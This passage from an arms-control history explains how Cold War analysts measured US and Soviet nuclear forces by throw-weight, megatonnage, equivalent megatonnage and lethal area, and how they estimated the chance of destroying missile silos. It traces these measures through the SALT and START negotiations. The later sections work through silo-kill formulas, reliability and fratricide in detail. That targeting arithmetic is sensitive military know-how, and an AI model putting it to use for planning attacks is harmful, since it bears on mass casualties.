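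Throw-weight also depends on distance, since a missile with a lighter load flies farther. For new types of missile, START I's *Throw-Weight Protocol* set standard distances of 11,000 kilometres for ICBMs and 9,500 kilometres for SLBMs. A new missile's heaviest test load had to be at least the maximum it was calculated to be able to carry that distance. This stopped a government from testing a large missile with a light load and declaring that load as its throw-weight. The first seven flight tests did not count unless the load in one of them exceeded the heaviest load in later tests by more than 20 percent or 250 kilograms, whichever was less.

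### Why spare capacity mattered

The Santa Fe Corporation analysts wrote that throw-weight can measure the potential for adding warheads. Suppose one missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms and another has 8,000, and half of each missile's throw-weight goes to the bus and decoys. If a warhead weighs 500 kilograms, the small missile can carry one and the large missile eight. If designers then halve the weight of a warhead, the small missile can carry two and the large one 16. The ratio is still eight to one, but the gap has grown from seven warheads to 14. If one side has 300 of the small missiles and the other has 300 of the large ones, the gap grows from 2,100 warheads to 4,200 without either side building more launchers.

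A country could also use the spare weight for more powerful warheads or more decoys. The CIA noted in 1976 that some Western observers worried about this, because smaller guidance systems and better packaging of warheads would let MIRVed missiles carry more. Adding warheads would take time, because it requires a new bus and new flight tests.

### How the Soviet Union came to lead

The Santa Fe analysts calculated that the Soviet Union took the lead in ICBM throw-weight in 1967, two years before it had more ICBM launchers than the United States. Its early lead must therefore have come from larger missiles. The analysts attributed the lead mainly to the American decision to deploy fairly small solid-fuel missiles while the Soviet Union kept building large liquid-fuel ones.

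James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, gave another reason for the American choice. He told President Ford and his advisers in 1974 that the United States had deployed many small warheads to show that it did not threaten Soviet silos, according to *SALT II*, the Department of Defense's official history of the negotiations. The CIA's account of the Minuteman does not mention this motive, and the missile's practical advantages would have been reason enough to choose it.

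In 1978 the Santa Fe analysts projected that the Soviet lead in ICBM throw-weight would reach 3.8 to 1 by 1986. The projection rested on an arms agreement that the two governments had not yet signed and on guesses about what Moscow would build under it. It left out submarine missiles, whose size depends on the submarine. The analysts also treated every ICBM as reliable and ready to fire, which overstated both countries' totals.

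Even the current figures were uncertain. Nobody doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead, but American officials' estimates of how much throw-weight its new missiles would add differed by as much as a factor of two. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing the SS-11 with the larger SS-19, which went into the same silos after they were modified. William Colby, the director of the CIA, said in 1974 that the SS-17 and SS-19 had double the SS-11's throw-weight. At the same meeting Schlesinger said that the new missiles had three or four times the throw-weight of those they were replacing. Paul Nitze, who had served on the American SALT delegation, put the SS-19 at up to three times in an article he wrote that year, *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*.

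### The case for limiting it

Schlesinger thought throw-weight was the main determinant of strategic capability. His argument started from the Minuteman missiles, which crews could retarget quickly and remotely with a new command system. A president could therefore use a few of them in a limited attack instead of ordering a full-scale one. If a Soviet strike destroyed the Minuteman silos, the United States would still have its submarines and bombers. But Schlesinger considered submarine missiles of the time nearly useless against silos, because their warheads were small and inaccurate. After such a strike, the president might have to choose between holding back and attacking Soviet cities, which would invite the destruction of American ones.

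Large Soviet missiles made such a strike more plausible. Each could carry several warheads, each powerful enough to destroy a silo despite a wide miss. Schlesinger told Ford's National Security Council that the SS-9 and SS-18 had eight times the throw-weight of a Minuteman III. He said that if Soviet warheads could land within a quarter of a nautical mile of their targets, 80 percent of those suited to hard targets could destroy all but about 100 Minuteman missiles. He expected Soviet guidance to improve, and an American lead in warheads would not help if the Soviet Union put MIRVs on its larger missiles.

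He wanted "essential equivalence", a rough balance between the two forces that included throw-weight. In 1973 his staff proposed giving each side 1,000 ICBMs and 3,000 ICBM warheads, with 3 million pounds of throw-weight for the Soviet Union and 1.7 million for the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 400 ICBMs, including all its SS-9s.

Nitze made a more general argument about crises by imagining that both countries scrapped their ICBMs and built thousands of new ones, each with a throw-weight of only 200 pounds. No single missile could then destroy more than one silo, and because some missiles always fail, an attacker would use up more missiles than it destroyed. Neither side would gain by firing first. Nitze did not expect Moscow to agree to this, but the example explains why he wanted to limit throw-weight rather than accuracy, since a limit on accuracy would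 be impossible to verify.

He also tried to estimate how much throw-weight a full attack would need, using invented figures because the real ones were secret.

| Target | Throw-weight for each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos and other hard points | 2,000 pounds | 1,200 | 2.4 million pounds |
| Areas of 400 square miles where bombers might be escaping | 3,500 pounds | 1,000 | 3.5 million pounds |
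| Areas of sea where a submarine might be | 15,000 pounds | 100 | 1.5 million pounds |

The total is 7.4 million pounds. Nitze's article gives 6.9 million because it counts 3 million for the bombers, which does not match his own assumptions. He concluded that the Soviet Union could keep about half its throw-weight in reserve. That is true if it had 15 million pounds, his higher estimate of what it might deploy, but with his lower estimate of 10 million, only about a quarter would remain. In later work he calculated the throw-weight each side would have left after an exchange.

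These arguments mattered politically because the next agreement would be a treaty, which needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Officials regarded Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured large defence budgets, as the key senator, and President Nixon let him choose the general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks. Jackson and his allies would have made it hard to win Senate approval for an agreement that left the Soviet Union with a conspicuous advantage.

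### The replies

Some of the best evidence against relying on throw-weight came from the Pentagon, whose officials argued in 1972 that nothing could protect the Minuteman force without limits on missile accuracy. A sufficiently accurate missile does not need a powerful warhead, so it needs less throw-weight. The Santa Fe analysts agreed that accuracy mattered more for attacking silos, and that throw-weight was related only very roughly to yield and not at all to accuracy. This objection grew stronger as Soviet guidance improved. A heavy warhead could make up for a wide miss, but with better guidance the main value of a large missile was that it could carry more warheads.

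The CIA also recorded the view that a force needs only a certain amount of throw-weight to cover its targets. If 2.4 million pounds is enough to attack every hard target, as in Nitze's invented figures, a country with 10 million pounds is not four times as dangerous to those targets. Nitze would have answered that the remaining throw-weight could be used against bombers and submarines or kept in reserve to deter retaliation. The disagreement was therefore partly about what the Soviet Union would try to do in a war.

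In 1973 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked what difference vulnerable ICBMs would make if the bombers and submarines could survive. The Joint Chiefs considered a successful strike on the Minuteman force extremely unlikely, and the Air Force, which operated the missiles, thought others had greatly exaggerated the danger. According to the Department of Defense history, the Pentagon worried about losing the missiles best suited to a limited attack, but never believed the American deterrent as a whole was at risk. This concern was narrower than the public comparison of throw-weight suggested.

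Another reply was that the United States had chosen small missiles and could build larger ones. Jan Lodal, who worked on arms control for Kissinger, pointed out that the United States led in accuracy, warheads and bombers. Nitze himself wrote that a new missile with four times the Minuteman III's throw-weight could fit in the existing silos and be ready for testing in about a year. He called this the quickest and cheapest way to keep parity, but conceded that it might not make a crisis more stable. A larger missile in the same silo would be a more valuable target, so closing the gap this way could worsen the problem that worried him.

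### Adding the bombers

All these comparisons left out bombers, which carried more than a third of American warheads in 1976. A bomber has no throw-weight, because it has no booster and releases its weapons near the target. The CIA tried the simplest substitute, adding the weight of each aircraft's average weapon load on an intercontinental mission to the missile total.

| Aircraft | Load the CIA assumed | Weight |
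|---|---|---|
| B-52D (American) | 4 bombs | 4,272 kg |
| B-52G and B-52H (American) | 4 bombs and 6 short-range missiles | 10,272 kg |
| Bear with a missile (Soviet) | 1 air-to-surface missile | 11,364 kg |
| Bear with bombs (Soviet) | 4 bombs | 5,444 kg |
| Bison (Soviet) | 2 bombs | 4,718 kg |

Counting these loads could turn a wide Soviet lead into the rough balance that the CIA found from the early 1970s. Norris and Cochran list 382 American bombers and 157 Soviet ones for 1976. The American bombers would have added 3.9 million kilograms if all of them had carried the heavier B-52 load, and the Soviet bombers less than 1.8 million if all of them had carried the Bear's missile. Both figures are upper limits. The CIA's American figure was lower because the agency counted only as many short-range missiles as the Air Force had bought.

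The total depended heavily on the weapons load. The Santa Fe analysts' maximum load of four bombs and 20 short-range missiles weighs 24,272 kilograms by the CIA's weights, more than twice the CIA's figure for the same aircraft.

The method also treated air-launched missiles and ICBMs differently. The CIA counted the whole weapon for an air-launched missile, including its engine and fuel, but left out the booster for an ICBM. The Bear's single missile therefore added more to the total than the ten weapons on a B-52G. In this case the error favoured the Soviet Union, but it also inflated the American total, because the B-52's short-range missiles had rocket motors that a strict comparison would have left out.

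Critics had a stronger objection, which applied even if the weights were right. Schlesinger and Nitze cared about throw-weight because it could be used to carry warheads able to destroy silos within half an hour. Bombers are much slower, and the CIA acknowledged that this made them less effective against silos. A defender can also destroy all of a bomber's weapons by shooting it down. Someone worried about a surprise attack on silos could therefore reasonably reject the combined total. A comparison of the forces as a whole still has to include the bombers, but weight is a poor measure for that purpose, and a count of weapons would be more informative.

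Nitze proposed roughly equal ceilings on the throw-weight of all missiles, with a "realistic allowance" for bombers, but he did not say how large the allowance should be. Depending on its size, his proposal could have required large Soviet cuts or almost none.

### From equal throw-weight to heavy missiles

American negotiators began by seeking equal numbers of ICBMs and equal overall throw-weight, as Nixon had instructed in November 1972. Kissinger later settled on an ideal limit of 6.5 million pounds for each side. This would have allowed all the planned American programmes and forced the Soviet Union to cut its own, but he doubted that anyone could negotiate it.

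In early 1974 the administration turned to the narrower idea of equal throw-weight for MIRVed missiles. Two of the options officials studied would have limited the total throw-weight of MIRVed ICBMs to 1.3 million pounds, exactly the capacity of the planned force of 550 Minuteman IIIs. By Schlesinger's ratio of eight to one, the same limit would have allowed the Soviet Union only about 69 SS-18s. With eight warheads on each missile, the SS-18s would have carried about 550 warheads, compared with 1,650 on the Minuteman IIIs. Unsurprisingly, Soviet leaders rejected equal MIRVed throw-weight at the summit that summer.

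The Vladivostok agreement of November 1974 limited launchers but not throw-weight. Schlesinger accepted this with little complaint. He told Ford that a throw-weight limit would have been better for both sides, but that the United States remained free to build larger missiles. His acceptance is in tension with his earlier insistence that equal launcher numbers would not make the balance stable.

The remaining task was to stop the Soviet Union from building more of its largest missiles. The Interim Agreement of 1972 had barred the conversion of "light" ICBM launchers into "heavy" ones without defining either word, and the November 1975 draft in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still had no definition. Soviet negotiators proposed counting any missile up to the launch-weight of the SS-19 as light. Schlesinger warned that with better fuel, a missile of that weight could have a throw-weight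 of 12,000 pounds, about five times that of a Minuteman III. He and Kissinger both wanted a limit on throw-weight as well.

SALT II adopted both tests, classing an ICBM as heavy if either its launch-weight or its throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM deployed when the two leaders signed. That missile was the SS-19. A year earlier the Santa Fe analysts had listed the SS-19 as heavy, so the Soviet heavy force looked smaller under the treaty's definition than in their study. Ford astonished Donald Rumsfeld, Schlesinger's successor, by saying that in return for the weight limits he had accepted a ban on cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres on aircraft other than heavy bombers.

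SALT II also limited the size of silos. The 1972 agreement had allowed their dimensions to increase by up to 15 percent, but the two governments disagreed about how to apply this. SALT II limited the increase in internal volume to 32 percent, which is the increase from making a silo 15 percent wider but no deeper (1.15² = 1.32). Making it 15 percent deeper as well would increase the volume by 52 percent (1.15³ = 1.52), so the treaty prohibited doing both.

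Neither side could build new fixed ICBM launchers or convert light ones to heavy ones, so the Soviet heavy force could not grow. But the treaty did not require the Soviets to reduce that force, did not limit total throw-weight and did not allow the United States to build a matching force. In 1973 the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs had asked for a limit of 313 modern heavy missiles on each side. James Wade, who directed the Pentagon's SALT task force, called the one-sided Soviet force of about 300 a "major inequity". The ban on a matching force would have been a practical loss only if the United States had wanted to build such missiles.

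### The cuts in START I

By early 1988, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Soviet negotiators had agreed to halve the SS-18 force, from 308 missiles to 154, and to drastically cut the lifting power of their missiles. START I, signed in 1991, contained both commitments. It allowed 154 heavy ICBMs. PNND's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* describes a side letter in which the Soviet Union promised to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, which would leave 154. With ten warheads each, the remaining missiles would carry 1,540 warheads, the treaty's limit for heavy ICBMs. The treaty also banned new types of heavy ICBM, and the two sides completed its reductions in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

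The treaty text published by the US State Department also capped each side's total missile throw-weight at 3,600 metric tons, or about 7.9 million pounds. This was a fifth less than the 10 million pounds Nitze had expected the Soviet force to exceed, but more than the 6.5 million Kissinger had thought ideal. American forces were already below this limit, so only the Soviet side had to make cuts.

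Much of the reduction came from the SS-18s. If each had eight times the throw-weight of a Minuteman III, as Schlesinger said, its throw-weight was about 8.6 tons, and removing 154 of them cut the Soviet total by roughly 1,300 tons. The remaining 154 would still have used more than a third of the Soviet allowance. New START, signed in 2010, set no limit on throw-weight, so a large missile and a small one with the same number of warheads counted equally.

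## Megatonnage and equivalent megatonnage

Throw-weight limits the warheads a missile can carry, but it is a poor measure of the damage they would do. The simplest measure of destructive power is megatonnage, the sum of the yields of all the weapons in a force. The CIA explained in 1976 that most older missiles lacked the accuracy and yield to destroy hardened targets, so analysts could judge them only by the damage they would do to unprotected targets such as cities. A wide miss matters little against a city, so analysts could leave accuracy out of the sum.

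American planners used megatonnage alongside warhead counts. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* listed both for the weapons on alert in each year of the plan. In one version, the alert force grew from 1,390 weapons with 1,530 megatons to 4,180 weapons with 5,450 megatons.

### The fall in American megatonnage

After the Cold War, the US Department of Energy published the total yield of the US stockpile in megatons for every year since 1945, in *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The figures cover every American nuclear weapon, including short-range ones, so they are higher than the total for the strategic force alone.

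| Years | First year | Second year | Third year | Fourth year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 4.19 |
| 1950–54 | 9.53 | 35.25 | 49.95 | 72.80 | 339 |
| 1955–59 | 2,880 | 9,189 | 17,546 | 17,304 | 19,055 |
| 1960–64 | 20,491 | 10,948 | 12,825 | 15,977 | 16,944 |
| 1965–69 | 15,153 | 14,037 | 12,786 | 11,838 | 11,714 |
| 1970–74 | 9,695 | 8,584 | 8,532 | 8,452 | 8,325 |
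| 1975–79 | 7,368 | 5,936 | 5,845 | 5,721 | 5,696 |
| 1980–84 | 5,619 | 5,383 | 5,359 | 5,232 | 5,192 |
| 1985–89 | 5,217 | 5,415 | 4,882 | 4,790 | 4,743 |
| 1990–94 | 4,519 | 3,796 | 3,168 | 2,647 | 2,375 |

US megatonnage peaked in 1960 and fell by almost half the next year, although the number of weapons rose from 18,638 to 22,229. The United States retired only 1,571 weapons in 1961. If they account for the fall, they must have averaged more than six megatons each. Norris and Cochran list several types of very large bomb from the 1950s, and the last bombs of one type left the stockpile in January 1962. Another large type left in July 1976, which may help explain the drop of almost a fifth in megatonnage that year.

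The number of U.S. weapons peaked at 31,255 in 1967, seven years after megatonnage did, according to the government fact sheet *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2010). By then the average yield had fallen from 1.1 megatons to about 0.4. In 1989 the United States had 22,217 weapons, 29 percent fewer than in 1967, but 63 percent less megatonnage. Most of that decline in megatonnage therefore came from lower yields per weapon.

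The force became more capable between 1970 and 1976 even though its total megatonnage fell by 39 percent, because the number of strategic warheads doubled and the missiles became more accurate. The Santa Fe Corporation analysts explained that better accuracy allowed designers to use smaller warheads, and that MIRVs then required smaller warheads because several had to fit within the weight previously used for one.

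McNamara argued in the early 1960s that very large warheads were poor weapons for retaliation. The huge missiles that carried them were difficult and costly to harden, hide or move, according to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*. A force could therefore gain megatonnage while becoming less likely to survive an attack.

The Soviet Union overtook the United States in megatonnage as the American total fell. *The Chart Page* (Nash, 1989) reproduces a chart from the Pentagon's annual report showing that the United States had far more megatonnage in 1960 but the Soviet Union had more by 1988. The Pentagon attributed the reversal partly to having introduced safer and more effective weapons. This explanation makes the Pentagon look good, but it is consistent with the American figures. The Soviet total was less certain because American analysts had to estimate Soviet warhead yields.

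### From energy to area

Megatonnage overstates the value of large weapons because the area a weapon destroys grows more slowly than its yield. The Santa Fe analysts derived the relationship by treating the blast as a sphere:

1. The volume of the blast is proportional to the yield, Y.
2. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the radius is proportional to Y^(1/3).
3. The area on the ground is proportional to the square of the radius, and therefore to Y^(2/3).

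The blast from a weapon with eight times the yield reaches twice as far and covers four times the area. In the State Department's 1967 table, a twentyfold increase in yield makes the 10-psi circle 2.75 times as wide, close to the cube root of 20 (2.71).

Equivalent megatonnage (EMT) applies this correction to each weapon and then adds up the results. A one-megaton weapon counts as 1. A 50-kiloton weapon counts as 0.14 under the two-thirds rule, so about seven of them equal a one-megaton weapon, compared with twenty under raw megatonnage.

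The CIA used the two-thirds exponent only for weapons below one megaton. For larger ones it used one-half, because few cities are as large as the area that a multi-megaton weapon destroys. The Santa Fe analysts used the same two exponents in their totals, and described the one-half exponent as an attempt to discount the part of the blast that extends beyond the target. Other analysts had used exponents up to 1, which gives raw megatonnage.

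The choice of exponent can determine which of two forces looks stronger. Suppose a Soviet SS-18 could carry either one 20-megaton warhead or ten warheads of 0.5 megatons each.

| Measure | One 20-megaton warhead | Ten 0.5-megaton warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Raw megatonnage | 20 | 5 |
| EMT with an exponent of one-half above one megaton | 20^(1/2) = 4.5 | 10 × 0.5^(2/3) = 6.3 |
| EMT with an exponent of two-thirds throughout | 20^(2/3) = 7.4 | 10 × 0.5^(2/3) = 6.3 |

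The single warhead has four times the total megatonnage of the ten smaller ones. Under the CIA's rule, the ten have 40 percent more equivalent megatonnage, but if the exponent is two-thirds for every warhead, the single warhead has more. The two loadings would have the same equivalent megatonnage if the exponent for the large warhead were about 0.61.

Neither exponent is correct for every target. Two-thirds is better for a city large enough to fill the blast area of a 20-megaton weapon, but for a smaller city even one-half may be too high. Neither version of the measure accounts for the fact that the ten warheads can also attack ten separate towns.

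Using equivalent megatonnage (EMT) instead of megatonnage greatly reduced the apparent advantage of large Soviet missiles but did not remove it. An SS-9 with a 20-megaton warhead has 39 times the megatonnage of a Minuteman III with three 170-kiloton warheads. Under the CIA's rule, the SS-9 has 4.5 EMT and the Minuteman III has 0.9, a ratio of about five to one. The Soviet force as a whole had overtaken the American one in EMT by the early 1970s.

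Bombers made the totals less reliable because the Santa Fe analysts assumed that every bomb had a yield of one megaton, although both countries' bombs ranged from a few kilotons to several megatons. If each bomb had been half a megaton, their raw megatonnage would have been 50 percent lower and their EMT 37 percent lower. The assumption affected the US total more, because bombers contributed the largest share of US yield until 1975, while ICBMs always carried most of the Soviet yield.

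### Lethal area

Lethal area is the total area of ground that a force could expose to a blast pressure of at least 15 psi. At 15 psi, according to the Santa Fe analysts, wooden, brick and reinforced-concrete buildings all have at least a 90 percent chance of severe damage. The calculation assumes that each weapon explodes at the height that exposes the most ground to that pressure.

The CIA's result, more than 29,000 square nautical miles for each side, equals about 38,000 ordinary square miles. The Soviet Union began to pass the United States on this measure in 1970. The American total had been falling, mainly because the Air Force was retiring its older bombers.

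For any fixed pressure, lethal area grows with the two-thirds power of yield, so it ranks forces in the same way as EMT with an exponent of two-thirds for all weapons, including very large ones. The Santa Fe analysts acknowledged that this favoured the side with the bigger warheads. They calculated that the Soviet Union took the lead in the lethal area of submarine missiles in about 1974 and would keep it through 1986, when they expected the United States to have more than three times as many submarine warheads. They noted that the American force could strike three times as many targets, which might be more useful if the other side had dispersed its people and industry.

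Adding up the circles also counts some ground twice. If two identical weapons explode one blast radius apart, the overlap is about 39 percent of one circle, so together they devastate 1.61 circles' worth of ground. The measure gives two, which is too high by about a quarter. Overlap would be most common in the largest cities, where an attacker would need several weapons close together. The measure also leaves out the possibility that the explosions could reinforce one another and do more damage than the separate circles suggest.

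### McNamara's standard of enough

EMT also gave McNamara's Pentagon a way to decide how large the American force should be. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* explains his policy of "assured destruction," which required the United States to be able to destroy Soviet society even after a surprise attack. In January 1965 he thought the threat of losing a quarter to a third of its population and about two-thirds of its industry would deter any industrial nation. The standard later became 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

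Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the office's damage estimates in a 1971 book. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives the estimates for the first two levels of attack. The number of deaths at the second level is calculated here from the percentage.

| Delivered warheads, each equivalent to one megaton | Soviet people killed | Share of Soviet population | Share of Soviet industry destroyed |
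|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | about 52 million | 21% | 72% |

The first hundred warheads exceed the standard for industry, and two hundred just reach the standard for population. The second hundred kill fewer than half as many people as the first and destroy less than a quarter as much industry. Enthoven and Smith wrote that beyond this level the returns would diminish sharply compared with the cost. NRDC, where Norris and Cochran worked, later called the bend in the curve of damage against number of warheads "McNamara's knee".

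The returns diminish because an attacker would strike the most valuable cities first. In the Santa Fe figures, about 200 urban areas accounted for 70 percent or more of each country's manufacturing. Once those were destroyed, further weapons would add little to the industrial damage. The Soviet population was more scattered, so deaths would keep rising after industrial losses levelled off.

In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said 400 weapons would kill over a third of the Soviet population, which does not quite fit this table. The table gives 21 percent for 200 weapons, so the next 200 would have to add an average of at least six percentage points per hundred, as many as the second hundred added. McNamara was referring to weapons averaging more than a megaton, which may explain part of the difference.

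The Pentagon planned for much more than the minimum. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, McNamara's staff thought that bombers, ICBMs and submarine missiles should each be able to deliver 400 equivalent megatons, for a total of 1,200, six times the level that met the population standard. The margin was meant to cover the failure of one or two parts of the triad. McNamara told Johnson that the surviving bombers alone could meet the requirement.

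The requirement applied to weapons that reached their targets, so comparing it with the EMT of a whole arsenal is misleading. A force with 4,000 EMT might deliver far less after a surprise attack, mechanical failures and losses to Soviet defences.

The standard also had a political purpose. William Kaufmann, who had advised McNamara, said in 1996 that it was mainly "a device to try to fend off the Air Force", which wanted a larger force. The calculation was useful in that budget dispute because it showed little benefit from additional weapons. This does not make the arithmetic wrong, but the choice of 20 percent was a judgment about what would frighten Soviet leaders, which no calculation of blast damage could establish.

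Keith Payne, a defence analyst, made a similar criticism in a paper published by Brookings (2012). He argued that such calculations only appear to give a mathematically precise answer to how much is enough. His example was a more recent claim that 100 American warheads could destroy Russian or Chinese society. Even if that damage estimate is correct, it may not show how many weapons are needed to deter an attack.

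### What equivalent megatonnage leaves out

EMT measures blast damage and ignores fire, which could destroy buildings that survived the explosion. The Pentagon's estimates of deaths also left out fire, so in this respect they were probably too low. Another *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on missile defence, attributed the damage to "blast and radiation alone".

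Fallout does not follow the two-thirds rule. The Santa Fe analysts noted that it depends on how much of a weapon's energy comes from fission, where people live, what shelter they have and which way the wind blows. Two forces with the same EMT could therefore cause very different numbers of fallout deaths, and raw megatonnage would not predict the difference either.

The CIA thought that EMT was a poor measure for weapons of 100 kilotons or less, because blast is a smaller part of the damage they do. This mattered most for the American submarine force, which had thousands of small warheads. The Santa Fe analysts pointed out that although the EMT of these warheads looked impressive, destroying a large city would probably still require more than one missile, and the attacker would have to time the explosions so that one warhead did not destroy the next.

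The most serious problem with using EMT to compare the two countries was that their cities differed, so equal EMT would not give them an equal ability to kill. The CIA had based its exponents on the best way to attack American cities, and acknowledged that Soviet cities would give different values. The Santa Fe analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could threaten more than half the American population with about 250 weapons of a megaton or more, roughly four for each of 60 cities. The United States would need over 1,000 weapons to attack half the Soviet population.

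The real difference was probably smaller than four to one. The American population figures covered whole metropolitan areas, including the surrounding counties, while the Soviet figures included suburbs for only the ten largest urban areas. This made the Soviet population look more scattered than it was.

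## Accuracy and the ability to destroy missile silos

EMT is a poor measure of a force's ability to destroy missile silos, because a silo can survive a very large explosion half a mile away. The other simple totals are no better. If engineers halve the average miss of a country's missiles, its launchers, warheads, throw-weight and megatonnage all stay the same, but the force can destroy many more silos. To measure this ability, analysts had to combine yield, CEP and hardness. Yield and hardness determine how close a warhead has to land, and CEP determines how often it will land that close.

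### The K factor

The simplest index of this kind combines yield and accuracy. Analysts called it the K factor, lethality or counter-military potential:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Y is the yield in megatons, and CEP is in nautical miles. The numerator is proportional to the area that a warhead exposes to a given blast pressure, and the denominator to the area over which warheads scatter. The Santa Fe Corporation analysts calculated a K of 3.4 for a 100-kiloton warhead with a CEP of 0.25 nautical miles, and 11.7 for a 5-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.5. They had used a lower exponent for large weapons in EMT, but for K they used two-thirds for every yield because a silo is a single point rather than an area like a city.

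Halving the CEP multiplies K by four, while doubling the yield multiplies it by only about 1.6 (2^(2/3)). Matching the effect of halving the CEP would take eight times the yield. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, puts the effect of halving the CEP at eight times, but the formula gives four.

To score a whole force, the CIA added up the K factors of all its missile warheads, with two adjustments to avoid giving too much weight to small or very accurate weapons. It used an exponent of 0.8 instead of two-thirds for yields below 0.2 megatons, and it capped each weapon's K at 148. The higher exponent lowers the score of a 170-kiloton Minuteman III warhead by about a fifth and that of a 50-kiloton warhead by about a third. It probably reduced the American total more than the Soviet one, since the United States had thousands of small warheads, but the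 United States still led. It also creates an odd jump in the scale, since a 200-kiloton warhead scores 24 percent more than a 199-kiloton warhead with the same CEP.

The cap deals with a more serious flaw, which is that K approaches infinity as the CEP approaches zero, although no warhead can destroy more than one silo. A force of 100 half-megaton warheads with a CEP of 0.20 nautical miles has a total K of about 1,575, and so does a single half-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.02. The 100 warheads would destroy, on average, about 50 silos hardened to 1,000 psi, but the single warhead could destroy only one. With the cap, the single warhead scores 148, which is still as much as nine of the less accurate ones.

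The CIA did not explain why it capped K at 148. By Leitenberg's figures, a warhead needs a K of 143 for a 99 percent chance of destroying a 1,000-psi silo, so the CIA may have chosen the cap because greater accuracy would add almost nothing to that chance.

### The chance of destroying one silo

The K factor does not include hardness. An appendix to the Santa Fe study shows how to bring it in and calculate the chance that one warhead will destroy one silo:

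1. Find the lethal radius (LR), the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo. For a hardness of h psi, one approximation is LR = (16Y/h)^(1/3) nautical miles.
2. Divide the lethal radius by the CEP and square the result.
3. The chance of destroying the silo is 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²).

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, half the warheads land close enough to destroy the silo, so each has a 50 percent chance of doing so. The analysts assumed that warheads scatter around the silo in a bell-shaped pattern and that an explosion destroys the silo if and only if it occurs within the lethal radius.

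For a half-megaton warhead and a 1,000-psi silo, the lethal radius (LR) is (8/1,000)^(1/3), or 0.20 nautical miles (about 370 metres). With a CEP of 0.20 nautical miles, the warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo. With a CEP of 0.12 nautical miles, LR/CEP is 1.67 and its square is 2.78, so the chance is 1 − 0.5^2.78, or 85 percent. Without better accuracy, designers would have to raise the yield to 2.3 megatons to get the same improvement.

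An attacker could also send a second warhead. If the two succeed or fail independently, the silo survives only if both fail. In the table, "85% reliable" means that 15% of the warheads never arrive or never explode.

| CEP (nautical miles) | K factor | One warhead | Two warheads | One warhead, 85% reliable | Two warheads, 85% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 15.7 | 50% | 75% | 43% | 67% |
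| 0.12 | 43.7 | 85% | 98% | 73% | 92% |

The more accurate warhead has 2.8 times the K factor of the other, but its chance of destroying the silo is only 1.7 times as high. If two perfectly reliable warheads of the same type are fired at the silo, the ratio falls to 1.3. A country with three times its rival's K factor therefore could not expect to destroy three times as many silos.

### The counterforce index

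To compare whole forces, analysts turned these chances into an expected number of silos destroyed. The Santa Fe analysts multiplied the number of warheads of each type by their reliability and by their chance of destroying a silo. If 90 of 100 warheads arrive and each has a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, the expected number of silos destroyed is 45.

The CIA thought that a simple sum of this kind could be too high, because fratricide and other practical problems would limit how many weapons a planner could aim at one silo. Its counterforce index, which covers only ICBMs, therefore leaves out the least effective types. The index counts warheads separately if each has more than a 50 percent chance of destroying a silo, in pairs if the chance is between 29.3 and 50 percent, and not at all below that. The lower limit is 29.3 percent because two such warheads together have a 50 percent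 chance (1 − 0.707²).

The next table applies both methods to 100 perfectly reliable half-megaton warheads attacking 1,000-psi silos.

| CEP (nautical miles) | Chance for one warhead | Simple sum | Counterforce index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 28% | 28 silos | 0 |
| 0.28 | 30% | 30 silos | 25 |
| 0.21 | 47% | 47 silos | 36 |
| 0.19 | 54% | 54 silos | 54 |

The index jumps at both limits. Improving the CEP from 0.21 to 0.19 nautical miles raises the index by 50 percent but the simple sum by only 15 percent.

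The CIA used 1,000 psi because analysts generally attributed that hardness to Minuteman silos. Since most Soviet silos were probably softer, the index may have understated what American missiles could do to them. The half-megaton warhead with a CEP of 0.20 has a 79 percent chance of destroying a 300-psi silo, compared with 50 percent for a 1,000-psi silo.

### Reliability and fratricide

The Santa Fe analysts assumed 85 percent reliability for both countries but acknowledged that actual rates varied. Leitenberg thought 75 to 85 percent was probably the best any missile could achieve. He criticised estimates that in effect assumed Soviet missiles never failed, and cited a former Air Force official's report that 40 percent of the newly deployed Minuteman IIs were out of service for repairs in January 1967. Lowering reliability from 85 to 75 percent would reduce the chance of two of the more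 accurate warheads destroying the silo from 92 to 87 percent. Planners could use warheads from two different missiles so that one failed launch would not lose both.

Sending two warheads creates the problem of fratricide, in which the first explosion disables the second warhead. Leitenberg describes several ways this could happen. Radiation could destroy the second warhead's electronics almost instantly. The shock wave and the hot gas behind it could destroy a warhead one or two miles away, as could the rock and dirt thrown up by an explosion near the ground. High winds could also blow the warhead off course.

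If the first explosion always disabled the second warhead, the second would still help, but only when the first failed to explode. With a CEP of 0.12 and 85 percent reliability, the chance of destroying the silo would fall from 92 percent to 83 percent.

The attacker could try to avoid fratricide through timing. According to Leitenberg, the two warheads would have to explode at almost exactly the same moment, or the second would have to explode at least five minutes, and perhaps as long as half an hour, after the first. During a long delay, the defender could launch the surviving missiles. Because both countries built their silos in fairly compact fields, an explosion at one silo could also disrupt warheads heading for neighbouring silos.

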